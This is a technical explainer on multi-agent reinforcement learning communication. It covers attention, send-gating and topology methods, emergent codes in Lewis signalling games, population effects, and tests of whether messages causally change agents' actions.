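Because attention weights add up to 1, irrelevant messages in a large team can together take most of the weight from a relevant one. If the relevant message has a score of 2 and the others have 0, it gets a weight of 0.79 with three senders but 0.07 with 100. With 100 senders, its score would have to rise to about 4.6 to get half the weight. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments. The paper's method computes each weight separately,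 as σ(w q·k + b), where σ is the logistic function, so irrelevant messages no longer take weight away from relevant ones.

Attention doesn't reduce traffic, since every TarMAC agent still broadcasts to all the others and receivers discount what they don't need.

### When to send

Sukhbaatar and colleagues noticed that many of CommNet's message vectors were close to zero, as if the cars had nothing to report. A vector of zeros takes up as much bandwidth as any other. IC3Net, introduced in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), adds a gate gₖ to each agent, equal to 1 if it sends and 0 if it doesn't:

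cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) C Σ gₖ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j

C is a learned matrix. Gradients train the message content, but they can't pass through the gate's yes-or-no choice about sending, so the gate learns from reward by a basic policy gradient method. Each agent has its own reward, and agents that compete learn to stop sending messages. In one competitive task, predators stopped sending once they had reached the prey.

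Agents on a cooperative team have less reason to close their gates because, by Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, information that carries no penalty never lowers the best achievable reward. A designer who wants to save bandwidth should therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for every message. Individual gates also don't limit total traffic, since all the agents may send at once. A scheduler that lets only a fixed number of agents send at each step avoids this.

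*When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box because the gate is trained only on reward and has no explicit measure of what teammates don't know. The paper proposes opening the gate according to how far the agents' beliefs differ, measured by KL divergence. For example, a robot that has just found an aisle blocked would send a message because its teammates still expect the aisle to be clear.

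### Who hears whom

If each of n agents sends a message to every other agent, they exchange n(n − 1) messages per step, or 16,256 for 128 agents. Learning which links to keep is hard because there are 2^(n(n−1)) possible patterns of links, about 10²⁷ for ten agents.

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) distinguishes three approaches: each agent decides for itself whether to send, the team learns a shared graph of links, or the designer fixes the links in advance. Fixed links are the simplest, and they usually connect nearby agents. In the hard version of the junction, cars that averaged only the messages of nearby cars collided in 21.1% of episodes, compared with 22.5% for cars that averaged everyone's. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so the shorter range at least did not increase collisions.

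However, information spreads slowly when agents message only their neighbours. It spreads faster in a doubling pattern, where 128 agents are numbered from 0 to 127 and each sends one message per round, first to the agent 1 place ahead, then 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 places ahead, wrapping round at the end. The number of agents holding a given piece of information doubles each round, so all 128 have it after seven rounds.

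| Links among 128 agents | Messages per step | Steps until news reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 16,256 | 1 |
| Two neighbours on a ring | 256 | 64 |
| Doubling, all seven distances at every step | 896 | 7 |
| Doubling, one distance per step | 128 | 7 |

The scheme in the last row sends 896 messages over seven steps, about 1/18 of the traffic of a single all-to-all exchange. But information can be seven steps old when it arrives, which is too late for two robots about to meet at a doorway. Agents also have to pass on what they received from others, so by the seventh round each message has to represent what 64 agents knew. That would take 2,304 numbers if every observation were 36 numbers long, and a fixed-size message can only summarize it.

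### Results with up to 100 agents per team

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the doubling pattern in ExpoComm, a method introduced in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent keeps a memory of the messages it has received, and an extra training task pushes its messages to reflect the state of the whole team. They tested teams of 20 to 100 agents on grid battles and pursuits and on maintenance problems, where each agent inspects or repairs one component of a larger system.

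The table shows the maintenance results when each agent sent one message per step. Scores are the percentage by which the team's reward exceeded the reward from an expert's rules, averaged over five runs. The comparison methods are random links, QMIX without a channel, and CommNet, which needs a central relay to compute its averages.

| Task | Agents | QMIX | Random links | CommNet | ExpoComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
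| Independent wear | 50 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| Correlated wear | 50 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 26.1 | 43.8 |
| Offshore wind farm | 50 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 53.7 | 64.7 |
| Independent wear | 100 | 12.9 | 21.9 | −65.9 | 27.3 |
| Correlated wear | 100 | −40.2 | −65.1 | −82.8 | 19.2 |
| Offshore wind farm | 100 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 |

The clearest gain came with 50 agents and correlated wear, probably because inspecting one component gives information about others that wear out with it. With 100 agents the gap looks larger, but QMIX's scores had a standard deviation of 96 between runs. On the wind farm the channel made almost no difference. ExpoComm also worked in larger battles than those it was trained on, because its links follow a rule that applies to any team size.

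Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*, let agents learn whom to address instead. At each step an agent decides whether to send, and if so picks one recipient. Every ten steps during training, the algorithm sorts the agents into soft groups and makes recipients in the same group more likely. To judge a message, it removes that message from the recipient's mailbox and recalculates the predicted return:

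A_send = V(mailbox with the message) − V(mailbox without it)

This is COMA's idea applied to messages. In battles with 20, 64, 81 and 100 agents a side, SCoUT won every evaluation game, while ExpoComm won 0%, 95%, 96% and 96%. In a second task, pursuers had to surround evaders, and the table shows the percentage they caught.

| Pursuers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94 | 93 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
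| SCoUT without credit for single messages | 72 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 58 |
| SCoUT without groups | 57 | 10 | 14 | 37 | 41 |
| ExpoComm | 86 | 58 | 62 | 72 | 69 |

These results are stronger evidence for SCoUT's training method than for communication. The only baseline without a channel was independent Q-learning, which lost every battle, but SCoUT trains with PPO. Without a run of SCoUT's PPO with the channel switched off, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from messages. Removing the groups also removes part of the critic, so that ablation doesn't isolate the effect of choosing recipients either. ExpoComm's 0% in the smallest battle may partly reflect the setting, since Li and colleagues had used a larger map for 20 agents and a wider field of view.

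### Measuring message efficiency

Success rates don't show what a channel costs. Zhang, Yu and Zhong proposed three measures in November 2025:

- The information entropy efficiency index (IEI) compares the entropy of the messages with success at the task. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record which message an agent sent.
- The specialisation efficiency index (SEI) measures how much different agents' messages differ, on the reasoning that agents sending the same thing waste bandwidth.
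- The topology efficiency index (TEI) compares success with the cost of communicating.

They add the first two to the training loss and use the third only for evaluation. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026), a follow-up from June, focuses on the IEI, which is average message entropy divided by task performance, so lower values are better. It compares CommNet, TarMAC, IC3Net and two graph-based methods on a junction with five cars. A second round of messages before each move raised the final success rate of most methods but added overhead. Adding the IEI to the loss made messages more compact while matching or improving performance.

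The ratio can mislead on its own. In the four-door task, a perfect code has an entropy of 2 bits and a success rate of 1, so its IEI is 2. A one-bit code succeeds half the time and also scores 2. A sender that always sends the same symbol has a success rate of only 0.25, but its entropy is 0, so it scores 0, the best possible value. During training, the other terms in the loss guard against this. Readers of a published comparison need the success rates next to the index, or a comparison of methods at the same number of bits.

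### Learned or designed messages

Designers often know what teammates need, such as a robot's position or next move, and can have agents send it directly. The August 2025 study by Hill and colleagues compared a free-form learned channel with messages about plans. Its two agents saw only cells within a distance of two and had to find and occupy different goals. In the learned channel, each agent sent one bit per step, with no set meaning. For the plan messages, each agent used a small learned model to simulate its next three steps, and a second network compressed this plan into eight symbols with eight possible values each.

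| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Communicated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The plan messages could carry 24 bits and the learned channel only one, so bandwidth could explain part of the gap. Hill and colleagues tried wider learned channels, but only channels with a single symbol of two or three possible values got above 1% success, evidently because the agents couldn't learn a code for the larger ones. They learned their messages from reward, as in RIAL, so the study doesn't show how a channel that passes gradients from receiver to sender would have done.

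Other details weaken the comparison. Replacing the learned bits with a constant lowered success by less than two points on a smaller grid, so the agents hardly used them. The team without messages never succeeded, which suggests that its training had collapsed, since agents wandering for 200 steps should sometimes reach both goals by luck. Hill and colleagues didn't blank the plan messages, so some of the gain may come from the planning network itself. The agents also had to learn what the symbols in the plans stood for, so the plans weren't strictly hand-designed messages, and no team in the study simply sent coordinates.

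The results still favour starting with content that the designer knows is useful. On a warehouse floor with 100 cells, a robot can send its position in 7 bits and its intended move in 3, so the robots only have to learn how to respond to these 10-bit messages. The designer can then add a few learned bits, trained with gradients if the simulator allows it, and keep them only if they raise the return enough to justify the extra communication.

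## How a shared code emerges from reward

When two agents learn a code only from reward, neither gains by using the symbols until the other does. Codes still form in many experiments, and the simplest signalling game is small enough that we can work out why.

### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how words could get their meaning by convention, even though people seem to need words to agree on a convention. In these games, one person observes the state of the world and sends a signal. Another observes only the signal and acts, and both want the action to fit the state. According to *A Survey on Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), which covers 181 publications, this game shaped much of the research on languages that artificial agents invent.

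The four-door task is a version of Lewis's game. A sender that always uses the same symbol for a given door has 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from doors to symbols. The pair's highest possible success rate depends on how many different symbols the mapping uses.

| Different symbols used | Number of mappings | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 84 | 50% |
| 3 | 144 | 75% |
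| 4 | 24 | 100% |

If a sender's random mapping is frozen and only the receiver is trained, the pair can still succeed 68% of the time on average. A 68% success rate is therefore weak evidence that both agents have adapted.

Separate training runs can produce different perfect codes. If a receiver from one run is paired with a sender from another, and each run is equally likely to end with any of the perfect codes, they succeed 25% of the time on average, no better than guessing.

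The initial stalemate, in which the messages carry no information, is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium.

### Why the first step is hard

With two equally likely states and two symbols, the whole problem fits in one formula. Four probabilities describe the agents:

- p is the probability that the sender uses symbol 1 in state 1.
- q is the probability that it uses symbol 1 in state 2.
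- u is the probability that the receiver takes action 1 after symbol 1.
- v is the probability that it takes action 1 after symbol 2.

Action 1 is right in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. The success rate is therefore

½[pu + (1 − p)v] + ½[q(1 − u) + (1 − q)(1 − v)] = ½ + ½(p − q)(u − v)

The gap p − q measures positive signalling, which means that messages depend on what the sender observes or does. The gap u − v measures positive listening, which means that messages change what the receiver does. The sender and receiver succeed every time if both gaps are 1 or both are −1, and these are the game's two perfect codes.

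The slope of the success rate is ½(u − v) in p and −½(u − v) in q, so the sender's gradient is zero if the receiver ignores the symbols. The slope is ½(p − q) in u and −½(p − q) in v, so the receiver's gradient is zero if the sender's symbols don't depend on the state. If u = v and p = q exactly, exact gradient steps leave p, q, u and v unchanged.

In practice, random starting weights and random exploration make the gaps slightly different from zero. Suppose the agents take gradient steps of size 0.1, starting with a sender gap of 0.02 and a receiver gap of −0.01. Each step adds a tenth of each agent's gap to the other's, so the sum of the gaps grows by 10% per step while the difference shrinks by 10%. The success rate is 50.1% after 20 steps, 52.6% after 40 and 75% after 52. If the sum had started at −0.01 instead of 0.01, the agents would have reached the other perfect code.

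The learning curve for a new code can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. A designer who stops the run at step 30 would conclude that the channel is useless.

Real agents have to estimate the slopes from noisy rewards. The sender has to compare two symbols whose success rates differ by u − v. It needs about 50 rounds with each symbol when this gap is 0.2, but 5,000 when the gap is 0.02, according to the formula for comparing two habits given in the section on separate training. If the agents stop exploring before then, they may never find a code.

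The problem is worse when one state is rare. Suppose an aisle is clear 90% of the time, and a teammate earns 1 for guessing correctly whether it is clear. By ignoring the messages and always guessing "clear", the teammate is right 90% of the time. A symbol should change its guess only if the symbol is more than nine times as likely when the aisle is blocked as when it is clear. Small accidental differences in the sender's behaviour fall far short of that ratio, so babbling is stable here rather than just slow to leave. Since many useful warehouse messages concern rare events, it makes sense to block the aisle in half of the simulated episodes until a code forms, then return to the real frequency.

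With four doors, agents can also get stuck on a partial code. Suppose the sender uses symbol 1 for doors 1 and 2, symbol 4 for door 4, and randomly chooses symbol 2 or 3 for door 3. The receiver opens door 1 after symbol 1, door 3 after symbols 2 and 3, and door 4 after symbol 4. The pair succeeds 75% of the time, and neither agent can do better by changing alone.

To improve, the pair needs a separate symbol for door 2. If the sender picks a random symbol in 10% of rounds, it sometimes tries symbol 2 for door 2. But the receiver sees symbol 2 used 19 times as often for door 3 as for door 2, so it keeps opening door 3 and the attempt earns nothing. The pair can still improve if the sender happens to drift towards using only symbol 3 for door 3, which doesn't reduce the reward. If the success rate in this game levels off near 50% or 75%, some doors probably share a symbol.

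### Rewards for signalling, listening and influence

Passing gradients through the channel reduces the noise in the sender's learning but doesn't remove the starting problem, because if the receiver's weight on the message is zero, the gradient that reaches the sender is also zero.

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) added one training term for the sender and one for the receiver. The sender's term, called the signalling term, favours messages that vary a lot overall but little in any one situation. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the sender uses symbol 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. Its messages then have an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0.47 bits within each state. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information a message carries about the state. Once the two probabilities differ,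 the signalling term pushes them further apart even if the receiver ignores every message.

The listening term favours receivers whose actions depend on the message. It compares the receiver's action probabilities with those of a policy that doesn't see the message. In the two-symbol game, with both symbols equally common, this difference is |u − v|.

Each agent can compute its own term, so the method doesn't need central training. Eccles and colleagues found that the terms made learning easier in a one-step game and improved performance in a longer task.

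Neither term depends on whether the agents agree, so the sender's gap could reach 1 while the receiver's reaches −1, and the pair would then fail every time. The task reward pushes the receiver back towards agreement with a slope of ½, while a listening term with weight β pushes the other way with a slope of β, so the receiver can recover only if β is below ½. The safe weight is unknown in longer tasks, so it is sensible to start with small weights and reduce them to zero once the messages affect behaviour.

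Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) rewarded influence instead, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns a bonus when its action or message changes what another agent does:

bonus = KL divergence between P(aⱼ | mᵢ) and Σ P(aⱼ | m) P(m), summed over all m

Here mᵢ is agent i's message and aⱼ is agent j's next action. The sum gives the probabilities of agent j's actions when agent i's message is unknown. If the sender uses two symbols equally often, and the receiver takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.1 after symbol 2, the bonus is 0.53 bits.

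A sender can earn this bonus without informing anyone. If it chooses symbols at random while the receiver follows them, the bonus is still 0.53 bits, but the pair succeeds only half the time. Jaques and colleagues tested agents with individual rewards, which gave the receivers a reason to stop following useless messages. In their two social dilemma games, influence rewards led to higher collective reward and more meaningful messages.

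### The first experiments with neural networks

Around 2016, researchers began training neural networks to play Lewis's game with images. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2017), Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni showed two photographs to both agents and told only the sender which was the target. The sender chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver used it to pick a photograph. The agents learned from reward alone and succeeded in 99% to 100% of rounds.

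One type of sender reached 99% with two symbols, although the photographs covered 463 kinds of object. Two symbols can be enough when both agents see the same pair, because the symbols could mean something like "the brighter one" and "the darker one". Bouchacourt and Baroni later found in *How Agents See Things* (2018) that the agents' internal representations of the images matched each other almost perfectly but didn't capture what the images showed. The agents could even play the game with images of random noise.

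Havrylov and Titov (2017) made the task harder in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. The receiver had to find the target among 128 images, and the sender could use a sequence of symbols. They compared learning from reward with a version of Gumbel-softmax, the method that passes gradients through nearly discrete messages. Agents trained with Gumbel-softmax learned much faster and developed more effective codes.

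In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2018), Mordatch and Abbeel placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks, where an agent might know that a teammate should go to the red landmark when the teammate did not. The agents developed short messages with separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents. When they had no communication channel, they used movement instead, for example by pointing or guiding a teammate. Mordatch and Abbeel trained the agents with gradients through both the channel and the simulated physics, and added a reward for reusing common symbols, which favoured a small vocabulary. Templeton, in *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language*, a press account of work by OpenAI and Berkeley, nevertheless described such agents as forming a language "without instruction".

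Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested how much such pressures matter in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One agent saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style that could take four values. The other had two rounds of questions to find out two of these attributes. After training, the researchers measured how often the agents got both attributes right for new objects.

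| Restrictions on the agents | Both attributes right, unseen objects |
|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | 25.6% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 12 for answers | 38.5% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 4 for answers, and no memory for the answering agent | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent can give every object its own number, but this code doesn't work for new objects. With four symbols and no memory, the agent has to answer the current question, using the same four symbols for colours, shapes and styles. A designer who wants a code to cover new situations should therefore start with a small vocabulary and enlarge it only if success on familiar cases is too low.

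It may be better to teach agents a language than to let them invent one. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents trained with MAPPO also learned to describe their observations in a small language defined by the researchers. In one task, the descriptions gave the compass direction of any prey in view. These agents outperformed three kinds of agents that invented their own codes, and worked better with new partners. The method requires a program that produces a correct description of any observation, which is easy to write for positions on a grid but harder for camera images.

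### Do larger populations produce better codes?

Increasing population size alone has not made the languages of neural networks more regular, although researchers expected it to because larger human groups tend to develop more regular languages. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues found in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022) that larger populations did not produce robust codes that generalised well. They then turned to other ways of using a population, such as having agents vote or imitate one another.

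The usual design may be responsible, because it gives each agent a fixed role as a sender or a receiver. Suppose the four-door task has eight symbols and two senders, one using symbols 1 to 4 and the other 5 to 8. A receiver that learns all eight always succeeds, even though the senders share no symbols. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication*, found that receivers adapt to the senders they meet, which weakens the pressure on senders to agree. They divided the population into sender-receiver pairs and limited adaptation between pairs. The agents could then communicate with partners they had never met, and larger populations developed more structured codes.

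*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) reports that larger populations developed more structured codes when their agents learned at different speeds, but not when the agents were identical.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, compared agents that alternated between speaking and listening with agents that kept one role. In each round, two agents from a population of ten saw the same scene, and the speaker used one of 100 symbols to pick out an object for the listener. After a success, the speaker became more likely to use the same symbol again. After a failure, the listener learned which object was correct, so reward wasn't its only feedback. Listeners also adjusted their own speech towards the symbols they heard. In the table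 comparing the two groups, "same symbol" is the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene.

| Scenes | Alternating roles: success | Alternating roles: same symbol | Fixed roles: success | Fixed roles: same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours | 99% | 93% | 97% | 6% |
| 2 objects in a photograph | 100% | 94% | 98% | 2% |
| 10 faces | 97% | 83% | 89% | 14% |
| 10 everyday scenes | 97% | 82% | 83% | 10% |

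Agents with fixed roles had high success without developing a shared code. Part of the difference between them and the agents that alternated roles came from imitation, which only the alternating agents used. But even without imitation, the alternating agents used the same symbol for faces 68% of the time, while adding imitation to the agents with fixed roles only raised their rate from 14% to 19%.

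A shared code also helps newcomers. The researchers added a new listener to populations of 100 agents that had reached 95% success. The listener needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the code of a population trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 for one trained with the strongest imitation.

Populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with about 100,000 rounds per agent, succeeded 99%, 97% and 96% of the time. Two agents used the same symbol in 91%, 92% and 92% of cases. The method scales to a thousand agents, but adding agents did not noticeably improve the code on either measure. The agents sent only single symbols, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger population would develop better combinations of symbols.

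Adding a third agent can help agents develop a shared code. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) examined agents that observe only the signal and their reward, not how other agents use the signal. Pairs could coordinate while interpreting signals differently, but these agents then failed with new partners. When three agents all interacted with one another, their average reward rose from 0.36 after 100 episodes to 0.96 after 5,000, and the agreement in how they used signals rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The three agents also adapted when a fourth joined.

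Other studies varied who learns from whom. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, found that when two groups with different codes came into contact, the majority's code took over. If the groups were balanced, they could form a new, simpler code. In a study of colour names, which the University of Gothenburg described in *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans*, agents that only played the game developed overly complex codes. When each new generation first learned from the previous one and then played the game, the names became similar to human ones.

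*Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each agent builds its own list of words and links each word to a concept, instead of using a neural network that has to learn a fixed list of symbols. An agent can invent a word when it needs one, and other agents can adopt it. Agents revise their words and concepts according to whether communication succeeds. The method worked on three large tables of data, and it tolerated noisy, defective and uncalibrated sensors.

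A larger study from the same two universities appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, its agents invented words and adjusted their meanings through local interactions between pairs, until the whole population shared a vocabulary. The researchers tested this on 37 datasets, including chemical measurements of wine, NASA data on planets outside the solar system, and images of birds and faces. Zhang's article gives no success rates, so it is better evidence of the method's range than of its accuracy. Because each word is linked to a typical set of sensor values, people can check what it refers to. That would be useful in a warehouse where robots from different manufacturers carry different sensors.

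### When interests conflict

Agents that share a single reward have no reason to deceive each other. A common alternative is to reward each robot for its own deliveries, so that its reward depends less on what the other robots do, but this can give robots a reason to mislead each other about where the shelves are.

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model shows how much information one agent can convey to another when their interests partly conflict. Suppose a robot needs an amount of help t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that only the robot knows. A dispatcher wants to send exactly t, but the robot wants t + b. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the amount sent and the amount it wants. With b at 0.1, exact reports can't last, because a robot that needs 0.5 would report 0.6 if the dispatcher believed it.

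A coarser code can last. The robot reports only whether it needs less or more than 0.3, and the dispatcher sends 0.15 or 0.65, the average need in each case. A robot that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to lie. In general, the largest possible number of different messages is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

This allows seven messages when b is 0.01, two when b is 0.1, and only one when b is 0.25 or more, so the message then carries no information.

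If the sender wins exactly when the receiver loses, the sender's slopes in the two-door game change sign. When the receiver starts to follow the symbols, the sender gains by reversing them, and the receiver then has to learn the reversed code. In every equilibrium, the receiver wins half the time, as it would without a channel.

Experiments with learning agents partly match this theory. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had two agents divide a set of items that they valued differently. Selfish agents could negotiate by making proposals, which had a fixed meaning in the game, but they did not learn to communicate with symbols that had no preset meaning. Agents rewarded for the pair's combined score learned to use these symbols, and Cao and colleagues suggested that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge.

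That conclusion was too strong. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) varied the conflict between a sender and a receiver and found that the agents communicated more as their interests came closer together. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms communicated even when they partly competed. In the negotiation game, a code emerged after a small change to the rules, provided that both agents benefited from communicating.

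## Testing whether messages change what agents do

A team may get more reward with a channel than without one even if its agents aren't communicating. The channel gives every agent extra inputs and weights, and both can raise the reward. An agent without memory can use the channel to store information if a teammate repeats back whatever it receives. Random inputs can also make agents explore more. The training method can matter too, since Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents trained to describe their observations did better even without a channel.

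### Messages that predicted actions but changed nothing

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on small matrix games. Each agent chose from two, four or eight actions and received its own payoff, so the agents' interests partly conflicted. Before acting, they took turns sending a symbol. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents saw both sets.

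After training, an agent's message predicted its own next action. Speaker consistency measures this as the mutual information between the two:

SC = Σ P(a, m) log₂ [P(a, m) / (P(a) P(m))], summed over all a and m

This measure is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the action. In the smallest games it was 0.29 bits, compared with almost 0 for random messages. The agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

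The researchers then retrained the agents with scrambled messages, so that each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. The agents could no longer inform each other, but each agent's messages predicted its own actions as well as before. The table gives speaker consistency in bits and the average reward in the smallest games.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
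|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.42 |
| No training of the message output | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.41 |

The correlation between messages and actions came from the network's architecture. Both outputs are computed from the same hidden layer, and training makes that layer's activations differ between situations that call for different actions. The messages therefore vary with the action even if the message output is never trained. Using separate networks for actions and messages removed most of the correlation.

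The messages were also redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the partner's action, and leaving out the message hardly reduced their accuracy because the payoffs already gave the information. The experiment doesn't show how often messages are redundant when agents hold private information. But many agents use the same network layers to produce actions and messages, so speaker consistency alone is poor evidence of communication.

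### Measures of signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues drew the distinction between positive signalling and positive listening used in the previous section. Their agents signalled without listening, and most measures at the time covered only signalling.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Signalling: the link between a message and the sender's next action | Misses messages about past actions or observations |
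| Context independence | Signalling: how closely each symbol matches one concept, such as a colour | Penalises synonyms and needs a list of concepts |
| Message entropy | Neither | A sender that always repeats one symbol scores as very consistent |
| Instantaneous coordination | Listening: the link between a message and the receiver's next action, in recorded play | Averages over situations |
| Size of the receiver's weights on messages | Listening: zero weights rule it out | Weights can be large when the messages have no effect |

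Averaging over situations can completely hide an agent's response to messages. Suppose a robot announces which of two aisles it will take. Its teammate takes the other aisle when it is carrying a shelf and the same aisle when it isn't, and each case occurs half the time. Every message changes what the teammate does, but across all the records the teammate's aisle is unrelated to the message, so instantaneous coordination is 0.

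Recorded play can also make agents seem to respond to messages when they don't. In a fully visible grid, Hill and colleagues found that one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1, and they interpreted this as systematic influence. But both agents saw the same goals, and the goals' positions could have determined both the message and the move.

Small samples inflate all measures based on mutual information. With four symbols and five moves, 100 recorded steps give about 0.09 bits on average even if messages and moves are unrelated. Shuffling the messages among the records and recalculating shows how much of a score is due to chance. Scores are harder to compare between runs. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the information between observation and action for an agent with a fixed rule, and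 got values from 0.004 to 1.000 bits, because the other agents' behaviour determined what it observed.

### Causal influence of communication

The causal influence of communication (CIC) is the information, in bits, that a message carries about the receiver's action when the experimenter sets the message. The experimenter keeps the receiver's observation o and memory fixed, feeds in each possible message m, and reads off the probability of each action a:

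CIC = Σ P(m) P(a | o, m) log₂ [P(a | o, m) / P(a | o)], summed over all m and a

P(m) is how often the sender uses each message, and P(a | o) is the probability of the action averaged over messages. The final score is the average over many situations.

Suppose the sender uses two symbols equally often, and the receiver takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after the other. The CIC is then 0.53 bits, which equals the influence bonus calculated for these probabilities in the previous section. If the receiver takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after both symbols, the symbol doesn't affect the action, so the CIC is 0.

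In Lowe and colleagues' games, CIC was close to its minimum. Their published values look large because the minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols instead of 0. In the smallest games the average was 1.408 nats and the minimum was 1.386, a difference of 0.022 nats (0.03 bits). In the largest games there was no measurable difference.

CIC can be low even when a rare message is important. If the sender in the example uses the second symbol only 1% of the time, perhaps to warn of a blocked aisle, the CIC falls from 0.53 to 0.025 bits, although the receiver responds exactly as before. Calculating CIC a second time with all symbols equally frequent helps detect such messages. A high CIC doesn't mean that the messages help, because a receiver can obey a sender that chooses symbols at random, as the discussion of influence rewards showed.

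### Step 1: train a silent control of equal size

The control has the same network, tuning and number of runs, but every message is a constant from the first training step. If agents with a working channel earn more reward than the control, the channel helped somehow. To test whether agents used it as memory, the designer can train another control in which each agent receives only its own previous message.

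A weak silent baseline exaggerates the benefit of communication. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, simulated a drone that sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle that has to drive there. With a learned channel, the team succeeded 98% of the time. The silent team never succeeded, because it settled for the smaller rewards available along the way, but a hand-written controller without a channel succeeded 24% of the time. The learned channel's gain was therefore 98 percentage points over the silent team but only 74 over the best silent strategy they tested.

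Agents may use messages even when their team earns no more reward than a silent one, since the silent team may reach the same reward through a fixed convention. A reward gap between the two teams doesn't directly measure listening either, although *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it that way. That paper also describes a blind agent that turned towards the prey one step after a teammate reported finding it. This suggests that the agent used the message, because it couldn't see the prey, but a single episode could be a coincidence.

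### Step 2: replace messages with ones from other episodes

Next, the experimenter takes the trained team and gives each receiver messages recorded in other episodes. These messages have the usual form and frequency but the wrong content. If the reward doesn't change, the team wasn't relying on the content. In the four-door task, a pair with a perfect code would drop from 100% to 25% success.

Many researchers silence the channel instead, usually by setting every message to zero. Performance may then drop only because the receiver never received all-zero messages in training, and neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a significant drop with both zeros and random values, which is more convincing than a drop with zeros alone.

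The size of the drop matters too, because a small drop can be due to chance. Hill and colleagues concluded that their agents actively used the messages, although replacing every message with a 0 lowered success by only 0.8 points on the fully visible grid. If they had run 1,000 episodes per condition, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.4 points. Detecting a true gap of 0.8 points would take about 12,000 episodes per condition.

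Replacement can also overstate a channel's value, because wrong messages can be worse than none. Suppose a receiver could guess correctly 70% of the time without messages, but has learned to follow a two-symbol code that is always right. With shuffled messages, it succeeds 50% of the time. The test shows a loss of 50 points, but a team trained without the channel would score only 30 points lower.

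### Step 3: set messages by hand

The experimenter now chooses the message and records the change in both action and reward, because a message can change the receiver's action without improving the reward. In the four-door task, the experimenter sends each of the four symbols for each open door. With a perfect code, the sender's own symbol gives a reward of 1 and the other three give 0. If the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver chooses a different door for each symbol, the CIC is still 2 bits, but the sender's symbol gives no more reward on average than the others.

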